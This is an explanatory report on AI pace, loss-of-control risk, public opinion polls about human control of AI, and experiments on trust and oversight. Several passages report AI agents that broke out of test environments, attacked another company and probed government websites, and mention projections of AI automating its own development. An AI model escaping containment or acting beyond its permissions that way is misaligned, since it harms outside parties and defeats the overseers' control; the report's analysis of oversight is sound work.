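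Anthropic argued in June 2026 that a pause by one company would merely change who leads. It proposed a verifiable arrangement under which several leading developers in several countries could slow or pause together. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further on 12 September, when he urged developers to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

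Those who reject his plan object to different parts of it. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that President Trump called the fears "a hoax" and rejected new rules. The events of July make the risks hard to dismiss entirely, although they don't show that a catastrophe is likely. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, argued that companies would pace AI safely on their own. Sam Altman of OpenAI also favored leaving the pace to companies, though he wants it to be slower. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wants laboratories to rely on independent evaluators and advisers.

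Self-regulation has to overcome the incentives that create the problem. For example, METR estimates that the pace has doubled at Anthropic, whose chief executive wants everyone to slow down. Most of the year that METR measured came before his appeal, so the estimate doesn't show that he broke a promise. A slowdown also has drawbacks. Chan and colleagues point out that faster progress would bring AI's benefits sooner and could speed up research on defences, so an agreement that slowed all research equally might delay tools that overseers need.

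Any agreement would also need a way to measure capability. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki proposes perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text after its basic training. On the company's scale, where lower is better, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and OpenAI's newest models score below 0.8. Sam Altman hopes that developers can agree on common limits. But in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on this measure, although they were released nearly three years apart. Almost all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training, so a limit set at GPT-4's level would have allowed nearly all of it. Scores also depend on the test text and on how a model divides it into pieces, which makes it hard to compare models from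 different companies.

### Where the experts stand

Few experts argue that overseeing highly capable AI is impossible in principle. Yampolskiy comes closest, while Bostrom and Russell treat control as a very hard problem that people might solve.

More people agree that nobody has solved the problem yet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio and a large international group of experts published in February, judged that the systems of the time lacked the abilities needed for loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. It defines loss of control as a situation in which AI operates outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. OpenAI's July incident would not qualify, because the company stopped its agents. The report also says that experts differ widely on how likely loss of control is.

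They differ most over what will happen if companies carry on as they are. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, which summarises an expert workshop, found no agreement on how likely automated research is to speed up dramatically and produce extremely dangerous systems, but concluded that the possibility justifies preparing now. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says AI that develops its own successor does not exist yet and is not inevitable.

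Mowshowitz is far more pessimistic. Writing as thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he quotes the writer Benjamin Todd's extrapolation that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and AI will do nearly all of it by the end of that year. That projection extends a steep six-month rise, and the last tasks to automate may well be the hardest. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the assessment and says it is not confident. Mowshowitz thinks such rapid progress would probably kill everyone, but he writes that the estimates could be wrong, the laboratories could choose to stop, or others could stop them.

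## What does the public believe about human control of AI?

Voters' views partly determine whether anyone forces AI laboratories to slow down, and pollsters asked about those views repeatedly in the autumn of 2026. The results are easy to misread because a person can combine attitudes to AI in almost any way. The same person may want people to keep control of AI, expect them to lose it, use a chatbot at work every day and distrust the company that built it. A poll that measures one of these attitudes is therefore weak evidence of the others.

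### Wanting people to stay in control

The AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, interviewed 2,140 American adults from 24 to 28 September 2026. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten called it "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers, and that 64% of all adults said AI is developing too fast.

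Human control and protecting American workers scored about equally high in importance. Only about half of the respondents considered promoting innovation that important, and slightly fewer said so about competing with China. These differences reveal something about priorities, even though it is easy to agree that human control is important when the question mentions no cost. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, did mention a cost, and 86% of adults supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slows development.

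"Human control" is also vague, since one respondent may picture an off switch and another a doctor who confirms a diagnosis. Questions about particular decisions are more informative. In a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults in June, people were generally open to AI doing administrative and medical tasks, but largely didn't want it to work without human oversight (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026, *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*). More than half would accept AI analysing scans and test results if a professional supervised it, according to CBS News' *Americans wary of AI in healthcare for diagnoses and insurance claims*.

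People want stricter limits on AI in decisions that could change someone's life. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a survey of 5,154 adults in July 2026. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make unsupervised final decisions on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for a medical procedure. For each of these, between 45% and 54% said AI should play no part. About a third would let it assist with hiring, and about a quarter with parole.

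Most people who accept AI in such decisions therefore want a human to have the final say. They probably imagine someone who reads the file carefully, unlike the testers who approved most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. A company could add a reviewer who misses almost every error and still satisfy the public's stated wish.

How much people want to restrict AI depends on the options a poll offers. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% of 2,000 American adults wanted an immediate pause in advanced AI until it is proven safe. The institute campaigns for stricter limits on AI, and its respondents read definitions of terms such as "superhuman AI" before they answered. A year later, Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development, and 47% chose to slow down while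 30% chose to stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety. Many people who endorse a pause when it is the only option they are asked about may prefer a slowdown if offered one.

### Expecting to lose control

The share of Americans who fear an AI catastrophe seems to range from a third to nearly three quarters, depending on the poll. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports a survey of 2,545 adults that ABC ran with The Washington Post and the polling firm Ipsos from 9 to 13 October. Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* covers a poll of 4,506 adults that ended on 5 October. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) covers a poll from mid-September.

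| Poll | What people responded to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Whether future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| The Express Tribune | The risk of AI destroying humanity | About two thirds saw at least a moderate risk |
| Reuters | Whether AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind | 62% of registered voters agreed |
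| ABC News | The risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% saw a high risk |

These results are compatible. Someone who thinks extinction has a 5% chance could be very concerned, agree that it could happen, and still not call the risk high. Quinnipiac's 73% also includes 35% who were only "somewhat" concerned. None of the four figures measures how many people expect a catastrophe, so a headline saying that most Americans think AI will wipe us out would be wrong.

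ABC News also reports that 62% see a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI. People could become dependent on AI even if they could switch off every system, as happened at the shop whose staff forgot how to process orders. Adults under 50 were more worried about this than older people, and majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans saw a high risk.

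People also distinguish between AI that acts on its own and AI that someone misuses. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Respondents had to pick one, so the share who fear autonomous agents could be higher than 33%. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll published on 18 September, most Americans were worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Better control over AI agents wouldn't relieve the fear of misuse, which more Quinnipiac respondents chose, because a perfectly obedient system would also follow a criminal's instructions.

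### Trusting AI, and trusting the people in charge

Pollsters often ask whether AI is good or bad, which is different from asking whether people trust it. A farmer may trust a new harvester to do its job and still think it is bad for the village. Rutgers comes closer to measuring trust by asking about confidence in AI to act in the public interest. In the summer of 2026, 46% of Americans had that confidence.

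When pollsters ask whether AI does more good or harm, offering a middle option changes the result. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on a survey with Bentley University, lets people answer that AI does equal amounts of both. In 2026, 52% chose this, 39% said it does more harm and 9% said more good. Quinnipiac offered no such option, and 53% expected more harm and 34% more good. The share choosing harm was therefore 14 points lower in Gallup's survey, and the share choosing good was 25 points lower. Part of the difference may arise because Quinnipiac asked about people's day-to-day lives and Gallup asked about society. People tend to judge AI more kindly when they think of themselves. In the ABC poll, 57% called AI bad for society, but only 49% called it bad for them personally.

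Trust in the people who run AI is lower than confidence in AI itself. In Quinnipiac's poll, 24% of respondents had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, while 45% had none at all. In Gallup's, 27% had some or a lot of trust in businesses in general to use AI responsibly.

Public confidence in government is not much higher. AP-NORC found that 31% of adults approve of how President Trump is handling AI. 23% said the Democrats would handle it better and 21% said the Republicans would, while 39% said they could trust neither party. In the Reuters poll, 57% of voters thought the Trump administration was not taking the risks of AI seriously enough, and 54% thought the same of Congress.

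Yet in a telephone poll of 1,000 likely voters in Georgia, taken from 7 to 15 October, nearly seven in ten said the government should do more to regulate AI rather than leave companies to regulate themselves (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026). This wording makes the question hard to answer for anyone who wants both government regulation and self-regulation. Julie Durham, a Republican who uses ChatGPT, told the newspaper that it has "got to be dual" and that both the government and companies should be accountable.

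Someone can reasonably want the government to regulate AI while distrusting the politicians now in office. A new law would satisfy that person's wish for human control but might not create trust, because they might also distrust whoever enforces it.

### Did the summer of 2026 change people's minds?

Between May and September 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments, attacked another company and probed government websites. If such events affect public opinion, answers to questions that pollsters asked both before and after should have changed. The table shows the most useful comparisons. The two from the University of Pennsylvania come from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

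| Question | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 31% in 2025 | 39% in 2026 |
| At least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly (Gallup) | 31% in 2025 | 27% in 2026 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 65% in February–March 2026 | 68% in June–July 2026 |
| AI's impact on the US will be negative (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 42% in February–March 2026 | 39% in June–July 2026 |
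| AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind (Reuters) | Roughly the same in August 2025 | 62% in October 2026 |

Americans' views of AI have recently become more negative in Gallup's polling, but this mostly reverses an earlier improvement. They were about as negative in 2023, when 40% said AI did more harm than good. Gallup's article gives no interview dates, so readers can't tell how many people answered before the July attack.

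Annenberg finished interviewing on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in and two days before OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible. Almost no respondents can have known that AI agents had done it, so the two waves are a good baseline but don't show how people reacted to the news.

The comparisons that do cover the summer show little change in opinion. The Reuters figure on AI getting out of control hardly changed in fourteen months, and Quinnipiac says its question on harm and good gave much the same result in September as in March. But in the Reuters poll, 57% of voters said the government should not use AI to choose the target of a military strike, up from 49% in August 2025, so people are still changing their minds about AI. Perhaps those inclined to believe that AI could escape control already did, and the news from OpenAI only confirmed their view.

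Nearly all these polls are repeated cross-sections, meaning pollsters ask a new sample of people each time, so they can measure how the total changes but not who changed their mind. Suppose 62 of 100 people fear that AI will get out of control. Ten of them then read about OpenAI's pauses and stop worrying, while ten of the other 38 read about the attack and start. The next poll will again find 62, although the news changed the minds of a fifth of the population.

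Something similar may have happened between the parties. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans told Rutgers researchers that they had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By the summer of 2026, it was 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans, but the overall share had barely moved. This doesn't prove that individual Democrats lost confidence, since different people answered each time and some people change parties.

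Panels, which interview the same people more than once, can show whether individuals change their answers. Of Annenberg's 1,320 respondents in the summer, 1,241 had also taken part in the spring. The correlation between their spring and summer answers about AI's impact on the country was 0.64, where 1 would mean a perfect match. Many people therefore gave a different answer after four months, though some probably had no firm opinion and just picked a different option.

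In Annenberg's panel, the share who want more regulation rose from 65% to 68%, but a survey this size can't distinguish so small a change from chance. The true change could be anything from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 7. The clear exception was opposition to new data centres in people's own areas, which grew from 49% to 61%. This may be because data centres affect people's electricity bills and the local landscape, while few people have had direct experience of a rogue AI agent.

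A third interview with Annenberg's panel could show whose views changed after July, but it couldn't isolate the effect of the incidents. In the same months, Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump called the fears a hoax, and candidates argued about data centres before the midterm elections. To estimate that effect, researchers would need further evidence, such as a comparison of otherwise similar people who had and had not heard of the incidents.

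### Other countries

Americans are unusually unlikely to trust their government to regulate AI responsibly. Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries in March and April 2025, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes the results. On average, 54% trusted their own government to do this. The United States came last, at 31%, just below Japan and Hungary. Singapore came first at 81%, followed by Indonesia (76%), Malaysia (73%) and Thailand (70%).

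Wording matters here too. In the same spring, Pew asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted various governments to regulate AI, but its question said "effectively" instead of "responsibly". Among Americans, 44% trusted their own government and 43% trusted the European Union. Across the 25 countries, the typical figure was 53% for the EU, 37% for the United States and 27% for China.

Trust in AI itself also varies by country. Stanford HAI cites a survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm that advises companies on AI. Overall, 53% of employees trusted AI for work. The figure was between 40% and 48% in most of North America and Europe, and much higher in India, China, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. The researchers recruited people online, and their Nigerian respondents were more urban and better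 educated than Nigerians in general, but differences between countries remained after the researchers adjusted for age and education.

Trust in AI seems to go with trust in the government that regulates it. The Southeast Asian countries where people most trust their governments on AI are also among the most optimistic about it, and many countries in North America and Europe are low on both. But there are exceptions. Only 32% of Japanese people trust their government to regulate AI, yet in another survey cited by Stanford HAI, more than 60% of Japanese respondents expected AI to create more jobs than it eliminates. In India, where 65% trust the government on AI, nervousness about AI rose by 14 points in a year, more than anywhere else.

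These comparisons don't show what causes what. A government that regulates well might make people trust AI, or people who like AI might give their government credit for it. A fast-growing economy could encourage both. People in some countries are also more likely to agree with any statement a pollster puts to them, which would raise both figures.

Fear of losing control of AI extends beyond the countries with the leading laboratories. The website Naked Science and the polling firm Russian Field asked 1,800 adults in Russia online from 3 to 6 November 2026 whether fears that AI could escape human control were justified or exaggerated. According to Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026), 18% called them definitely justified and 41% rather justified, while 31% thought them exaggerated. The fear was most common among people over 60 (68%)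 and least common among those under 30 (49%). In the United States, young adults are now at least as wary of AI as older adults. In the ABC poll, 65% of those under 30 called it bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over.

Google also worked with Ipsos on an international survey, in which 58% put advancing science, medicine and other fields through AI ahead of protecting industries through regulation (41%). Google sells AI, and offering these two options suits its interests. Neither option fit well for people who want regulation to keep AI safe rather than to protect an industry, so the result is weak evidence about whether the public wants AI to stay under human control.

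### Why people use what they distrust

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 people, found that 49% of American adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from a third in 2024. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 52% are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Among people over 30, most of that rise came in the first two years.

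Annenberg's figures show that the people who use AI and the people who worry about it are partly different groups. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 54% expected it to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. This may be because people who like AI use it more, or because using it reassures them.

But the overlap is large. In Rutgers' survey, 72% of adults had used a major AI tool and fewer than 10% would let AI decide alone whom to hire. At least 62% of adults must therefore have used AI without being willing to give it that power. Nearly half of daily users (48%) said they were worried about AI, about the same as among adults in general. And 63% of Annenberg's heavy users thought the government had done too little to regulate it. (Rutgers recruited people who had signed up for online surveys, who may use AI more than average. Annenberg and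 Pew use panels built by random selection, which usually represent the population better.)

Katherine Ognyanova, who co-wrote the Rutgers report, says people adopt AI "because it is useful, convenient or expected of us". Nearly a third of employed adults say their job requires them to use AI. Others may not know they are dealing with it. In Pew's healthcare survey, 46% couldn't say whether anyone had ever used AI in their care.

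People who do choose to use AI often need very little trust in it. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe can check the ingredients before cooking, and a bad recipe ruins only one dinner. She depends on AI far more when it decides whether she gets a loan, because she can't check the decision and may not be able to reverse it. She can consistently use AI for recipes and object to its use for loans. Giving up the chatbot would also lose her the time it saves without reducing the risks she fears for society. Rising use is therefore poor evidence that the public accepts how companies and governments control AI.

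Regular use doesn't seem to teach people much about the systems either. Among daily users, 82% told Rutgers researchers that they understood the basics of how AI works. But when asked to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, they got 49% right on average, about what they would have got by guessing. The average for all respondents was 48%.

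## Do people trust AI more when they feel in control of it?

Most people who accept AI in important decisions want a human to have the final say, so they might also trust AI more when they feel in control of it. Experiments partly support this for tools that people operate themselves. But when a government uses AI to make decisions about its citizens, their trust can rise even as they feel they are losing control.

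### What people judge when they trust

Most psychologists who study trust in AI start from a model that Mayer, Davis and Schoorman published in 1995 to explain trust within organisations. It defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. In the model, people base trust on their view of the other party's ability, benevolence (whether it means them well) and integrity (whether it keeps to principles they accept). For example, a patient trusts a surgeon if she thinks he operates well, wants her to recover and would be honest about the risks.

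Under this definition, trust doesn't depend on being able to monitor or control the other party. Control is closer to a substitute for trust. A customer who can reverse any payment her bank makes is less vulnerable, so she has less need to trust the bank. Being offered this control might also improve her opinion of the bank, because a bank that planned to cheat her would be unlikely to offer it.

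In 2004 Lee and See applied similar ideas to machines. They mainly asked whether people's trust matches what a machine can do. Too much trust can lead to automation bias, and too little to algorithm aversion. Control matters because an operator can take over when she doubts the machine, and may learn from doing so how good it is. If it is bad, more control should therefore lower her trust.

*Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes judging that a system is trustworthy from trusting it, and both from trusting behaviour, such as following its advice. These often diverge. In one study it cites, people said they trusted AI advisers less than human ones on moral questions, but changed their minds about equally after advice from either. Researchers who count how often people use an AI may therefore reach a different conclusion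 from those who ask people whether they trust it.

### When trust rises and felt control falls

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, measured trust and perceived control in the same experiment. They start from principal-agent theory, which studies what happens when one party hands a task to a delegate who knows more about it. If the delegate is an AI system, they expect that people may be unable to understand its decisions (assessability), take the task back (dependency) or challenge a decision (contestability).

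The experiment had 1,198 participants in the United Kingdom. Each read three descriptions of how a government might work, covering tax returns, welfare applications and decisions about bail. Each description came in one of five versions, chosen at random. For tax returns, the versions were:

- **People do the work.** Trained officials check returns by hand, which is slow and tedious, and they sometimes make mistakes.
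- **AI with benefits.** AI checks every return in seconds, so refunds arrive sooner and the tax office costs less to run.
- **Benefits and dependency.** The office has also laid off so many auditors that it can't find the cause of a systematic error or return to checking by hand.
- **Benefits and lack of contestability.** A human still officially signs every assessment but has no time to review most of them, and the AI also handles the first round of objections.
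- **Benefits and lack of assessability.** Nobody knows which criteria the AI uses, and its manufacturer refuses to disclose them.

After each description, participants answered questions about trust in government and about losing control, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Version | Trust in government | Sense of lost control |
|---|---|---|
| People do the work | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI with benefits | 3.71 | 4.50 |
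| Benefits and dependency | 2.70 | 5.43 |
| Benefits and lack of contestability | 2.76 | 5.36 |
| Benefits and lack of assessability | 2.66 | 5.43 |

Describing only the benefits of AI raised trust by half a point, but it also made people feel less in control. The wording of the questions helps to explain this. One of the two questions about trust was whether the government makes "quick and good decisions", which is about ability, and a tax office that pays refunds sooner seems more capable. The questions about control were whether "we are losing control" over important government decisions and whether "anonymous forces" make decisions that affect people's lives. Someone can think that the tax office does its job better while also feeling that people have less control over it.

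Even the favourable description made people feel less in control, and a pre-test with 301 other people suggests this was because readers inferred that the government would become somewhat dependent on AI. In the pre-test, that description raised agreement that the government could no longer function without AI by 0.81 points, about half as much as the explicit warning about dependency did (1.57 points).

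Wuttke and colleagues fear a "failure by success", in which a government gains trust by using AI for routine work, expands its use, and then loses that trust when people notice the drawbacks. Their results fit this prediction, as between 66% and 71% of those who read a warning wanted the state to use less AI. However, the experiment didn't follow anyone over time, and only used the warnings as a substitute for what people might learn later.

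The version with benefits also differed from the first in the quality of service it described. The officials in the first version were slow and made mistakes, while the AI was fast and its description mentioned no errors. So the extra trust may be a response to good service. The experiment would have needed a version with fast, accurate officials to separate the effect of good service from the effect of using AI.

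The warnings were also strongly worded. The tax version of the contestability warning describes the AI as an "anonymous machine", which is close to the wording of the question about anonymous forces, and ends with a "dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus". The assessability warning adds accusations that the AI favours wealthy taxpayers, so readers may have been reacting to unfairness as well as secrecy.

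Wuttke and colleagues call the effects robust in all three areas, but this is truer of the warnings' effect on the sense of lost control than of their effect on trust. In the welfare scenarios, the warnings about dependency and contestability lowered trust by 0.24 and 0.20 points, too little to distinguish from chance.

The experiment also measured trust in government, not in AI, and used imagined scenarios. It doesn't show that losing control makes people lose trust either. Trust rose by 0.5 points, which could mean, for example, that faster refunds raised it by 0.8 and the feeling of lost control lowered it by 0.3, or that the refunds raised it by 0.5 and the feeling of lost control made no difference. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would have to vary how much control people have while keeping the speed, accuracy and fairness of the service the same.

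### A little control over a forecast

Experiments on tools that people use themselves come closer to this. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked 288 people to predict American high-school students' percentiles in a maths test, with a bonus for accuracy (a student at the 70th percentile did better than 70% of all students). In most versions, participants had to choose in advance between their own predictions and those of a statistical model, which they knew was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average.

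When participants could adjust each of the model's predictions by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose the model, compared with 32% when they had to accept its predictions unchanged.

Another experiment, with 816 people, tested how much control people needed. When they couldn't change the model's predictions, 47% chose to use it. That rose to 71% when they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, and it was still 71% with a limit of 5 percentiles and 68% with a limit of 2. A change of 2 percentiles can hardly correct a model that is off by 17.5, so a company could make an AI tool more popular by adding a control that changes almost nothing.

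These figures show what people chose to use, which isn't the same as what they trusted. In a third experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues assigned each of 818 people a method and asked for their opinion of it. People who could adjust the model's predictions were clearly more satisfied than those who had to accept them. They were only slightly more confident that the method had worked well, and that difference could be due to chance. But they did think better of the model compared with themselves, and in the next round 30% of them chose to use it without any adjustments, compared with 12% of the others. (The others had made no predictions in the first round and so had not found out how inaccurate their own might be, which may explain part of this.)

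Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, gave 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students, the same kind of task but let them choose between predictions from the model and predictions from another person. Participants knew that both were equally accurate on average. The table compares the results, including those from a further experiment in which Dietvorst and colleagues offered some people another person's predictions instead of a model's.

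| Experiment | What people could choose | What they could choose instead | Chose it without control | Chose it with control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues, 288 people | Model | Own predictions | 32% | 73% to 76% |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, 816 people | Model | Own predictions | 47% | 68% to 71% |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, further experiment | Model | Own predictions | 46% | 69% |
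| Dietvorst and colleagues, further experiment | Another person's predictions | Own predictions | 21% | 41% |
| Sele and Chugunova | Model | Another person's predictions | 66% | 73% |

Control increased people's willingness to use another person's predictions by about as much as it increased their willingness to use the model's. People may dislike committing themselves to anyone else's judgement, whether a machine's or a person's. This would also explain why the effect was only 7 percentage points in Sele and Chugunova's experiment, where nobody could rely entirely on their own judgement.

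Control also raised people's confidence in their predictions from 41 to 48 on a 100-point scale, but their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. They were least likely to correct the predictions with the largest errors. Even so, the vast majority thought that a human should almost always monitor an algorithm's decisions. In Dietvorst and colleagues' first two experiments, people who could make limited adjustments did better overall, because many would otherwise have relied on their own, much worse predictions. Whether control improves the results therefore depends on what people would do without it.

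It is also uncertain how reliably control makes people more willing to use an algorithm. In a later paper, also called *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Cheng and Chouldechova (2023) repeated an earlier experiment on control over a model's predictions and only partly confirmed its result. They also let people influence the model's design. Choosing the training algorithm made people more willing to use the model, but choosing which facts it considered did not. Giving people control over both the design and the predictions worked no better than giving them control over either alone.

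### Does it help to know that someone is checking?

Most people will never adjust an AI's output themselves and can only be told that somebody else reviews it. *In AI We Trust?*, a 2019 study using written scenarios, found some evidence that this increases trust. When AI made the decision, participants trusted it more if people had trained it than if automated methods had, but the training method made no difference when a human made the decision. The study concludes that people want a human involved in either the training or the decision.

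Participants knew little about how well these humans did their job. One reported trusting the data scientists "to know what they're doing". Another pointed out that the data scientists could train the AI to be unfair and outsiders would have no way to tell. Having a human involved was enough to reassure the first participant but not the second, who wanted information.

More visible checking doesn't necessarily produce more trust. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) reversed the usual roles and had AI check a human. In their simulation, 157 people planned a semester's courses with an adviser, who in some cases overlooked an invalid choice. The adviser worked alone, asked an AI to check the plan, or had an AI monitor the conversation and flag mistakes automatically. Every mistake was corrected, so all participants ended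 up with a valid timetable.

People who had seen the adviser make a mistake still trusted the adviser less and were less willing to return. How the checking was arranged had no detectable effect on trust in the adviser, the AI or the two as a team, and catching mistakes did not increase trust in the AI. This is only weak evidence that the arrangement doesn't matter, because the experiment's six groups had only about 26 people each. Trust fell least when the AI monitored automatically, but the difference could be due to chance.

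If people react in the same way when a human corrects an AI, seeing oversight work could reduce their trust in the AI somewhat, because each correction reveals a mistake. A company that wants its AI to look reliable then has a reason to hide corrections. Customers might end up trusting an AI whose reviewers never seem to find mistakes, whether the AI makes none or the reviewers aren't looking for them.

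Wuttke and colleagues' tax and welfare scenarios suggest that this kind of trust is fragile. In the version about contestability, a human officially approves every decision but seldom reviews one. Trust in government was lower in this version than when officials did all the work, though only slightly for welfare. The version also described staff cuts and difficult appeals, so we can't tell how much the lack of review mattered by itself. A better test would describe the same AI and appeals process to everyone, but tell only some people how rarely the human reviews a decision.

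### What else makes people trust AI

Perceived competence probably matters at least as much as control. Everett and colleagues call it a key predictor of trust in AI, and report that trust falls quickly when an algorithm makes mistakes, especially on tasks people consider easy. When control and competence had opposite effects on trust in the British experiment, the government gained trust by seeming more competent.

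Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025), in *Beyond Algorithm Aversion*, had people weigh control against results. In one experiment, 211 people imagined investing a tenth of their monthly income with the help of an algorithm or a human expert. Each option had an expected profit of 3% or 21%, and either did or did not give participants the final say over the investment. For example, a participant might have to choose between an expert who offered a 3% profit and the final say, and an algorithm that offered a 21% profit but invested the money automatically.

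Overall, people showed no reliable preference for the human. Across three experiments with 841 people, which also covered dating, control and benefits both affected people's choices, but which mattered more depended on the context. People may give up control if they expect enough in return, though they would probably be less willing to do so with real money than with imaginary money.

Competence isn't enough to earn trust when people object to what a system is for. Everett and colleagues note that people strongly distrust autonomous weapons, largely because they consider them less moral than soldiers, even though such weapons could be more efficient. Perceived fairness can matter in the same way. An applicant who thinks hiring software discriminates against her has no reason to trust it more because it is fast and consistent.

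People may also trust an AI because they trust the institution that uses it. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes and found that trust in institutions can substitute for confidence in the AI itself. A patient who has been well treated at her hospital may accept its diagnostic AI without asking how it works or who checks it. But nearly 60% of the studies used surveys and only about 12% used survey experiments, so much of this evidence can't establish cause and effect. The same limitation applies to the link between using AI and being optimistic about it in polls such as Annenberg's.

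Human control of AI reassures people only if they trust the humans in control. Distrust of other people can increase trust in AI, as the title of *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025) suggests. For example, a man who expects the officials at his benefits office to be prejudiced against him may prefer an algorithm that they can't overrule. Telling him that an official has the final say would make him trust the decision less.

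### Control for the user and control for everyone else

In the forecasting experiments, the person who adjusted the prediction also received the bonus. When an organisation uses AI to make decisions about other people, the person operating the system may not be the one affected by the result. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that research on human oversight focuses too much on the operator. It also asks whether the person affected can understand, question and reshape the decision.

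Suppose a benefits office lets its caseworkers change the AI's proposed payment by up to £20 a week. Dietvorst and colleagues' results suggest that this may make the caseworkers more willing to use the system. A claimant whose payment is £60 too low gains little, because her caseworker can correct only a third of the error, and only if he notices it. She may not even know that he can change the payment. The office could then report that its staff like the system and control it, while she feels as powerless as before.

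Giving one group more control over AI can also reduce another group's control. FAI's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026), a post by an American think tank, describes surveys in which 86% of business leaders said that full ownership and control of the AI they use should be a priority. Young Americans in focus groups worried that AI was shifting control from workers to their employers. If an employer can adjust every setting of a scheduling system, the employer may trust it more, while the employees whose shifts it decides may trust it less.

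The person affected by a decision can have a different kind of control, such as a right to appeal to a human. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Xia, Tomaino and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes such an appeal from human review before the decision reaches her. Advance review requires someone to check every case, including the many that nobody would dispute. An appeals process directs human attention to disputed cases and lets the person affected decide when to ask for it. But she first has to notice that something is wrong, and if she was denied money, she may have to live without it until someone hears her case.

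Even a fast and fair appeal would give her control only over her own payment, not over whether the office should use AI, how many caseworkers it should keep or who should supply the software. Governments make those decisions, and she can influence them only through elections, campaigns and other collective action. She could therefore win her appeal and still agree with the statement in Wuttke and colleagues' survey that "we are losing control over the important decisions of government".

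## What would give the public good reason to trust the oversight?

The claimant at the benefits office can appeal against her own payment, but she can't find out whether the AI system usually gets payments right, or whether anyone would notice if it stopped. Most people are in a similar position with advanced AI. They can't read the logs, test the models or sit in on the decision to release one, so they depend on people who can.

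### Well-placed trust

In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill wants people to trust the trustworthy and refuse to trust everyone else. She therefore rejects the aim of raising public trust, which companies and governments often adopt because they see distrust as the problem. She gives the example of investors who trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff too much and gave him their savings.

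In a lecture on the University of Cambridge's website, she adds that nobody can remove the need for trust altogether, because all guarantees are incomplete. A reader can multiply 89 by 97 herself instead of trusting someone else's answer. But if she relies on METR's assessment of Anthropic, she has to trust METR, and if a government inspected METR, she would have to trust the inspectors. An extra check still helps her if the checker has less reason than the company to mislead her.

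*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, 2020) defines trust in an AI system as the expectation that it will keep some explicit or implicit contract, for example that a diagnostic program works as well for women as for men. The system is trustworthy if it can keep the contract. Trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness caused it.

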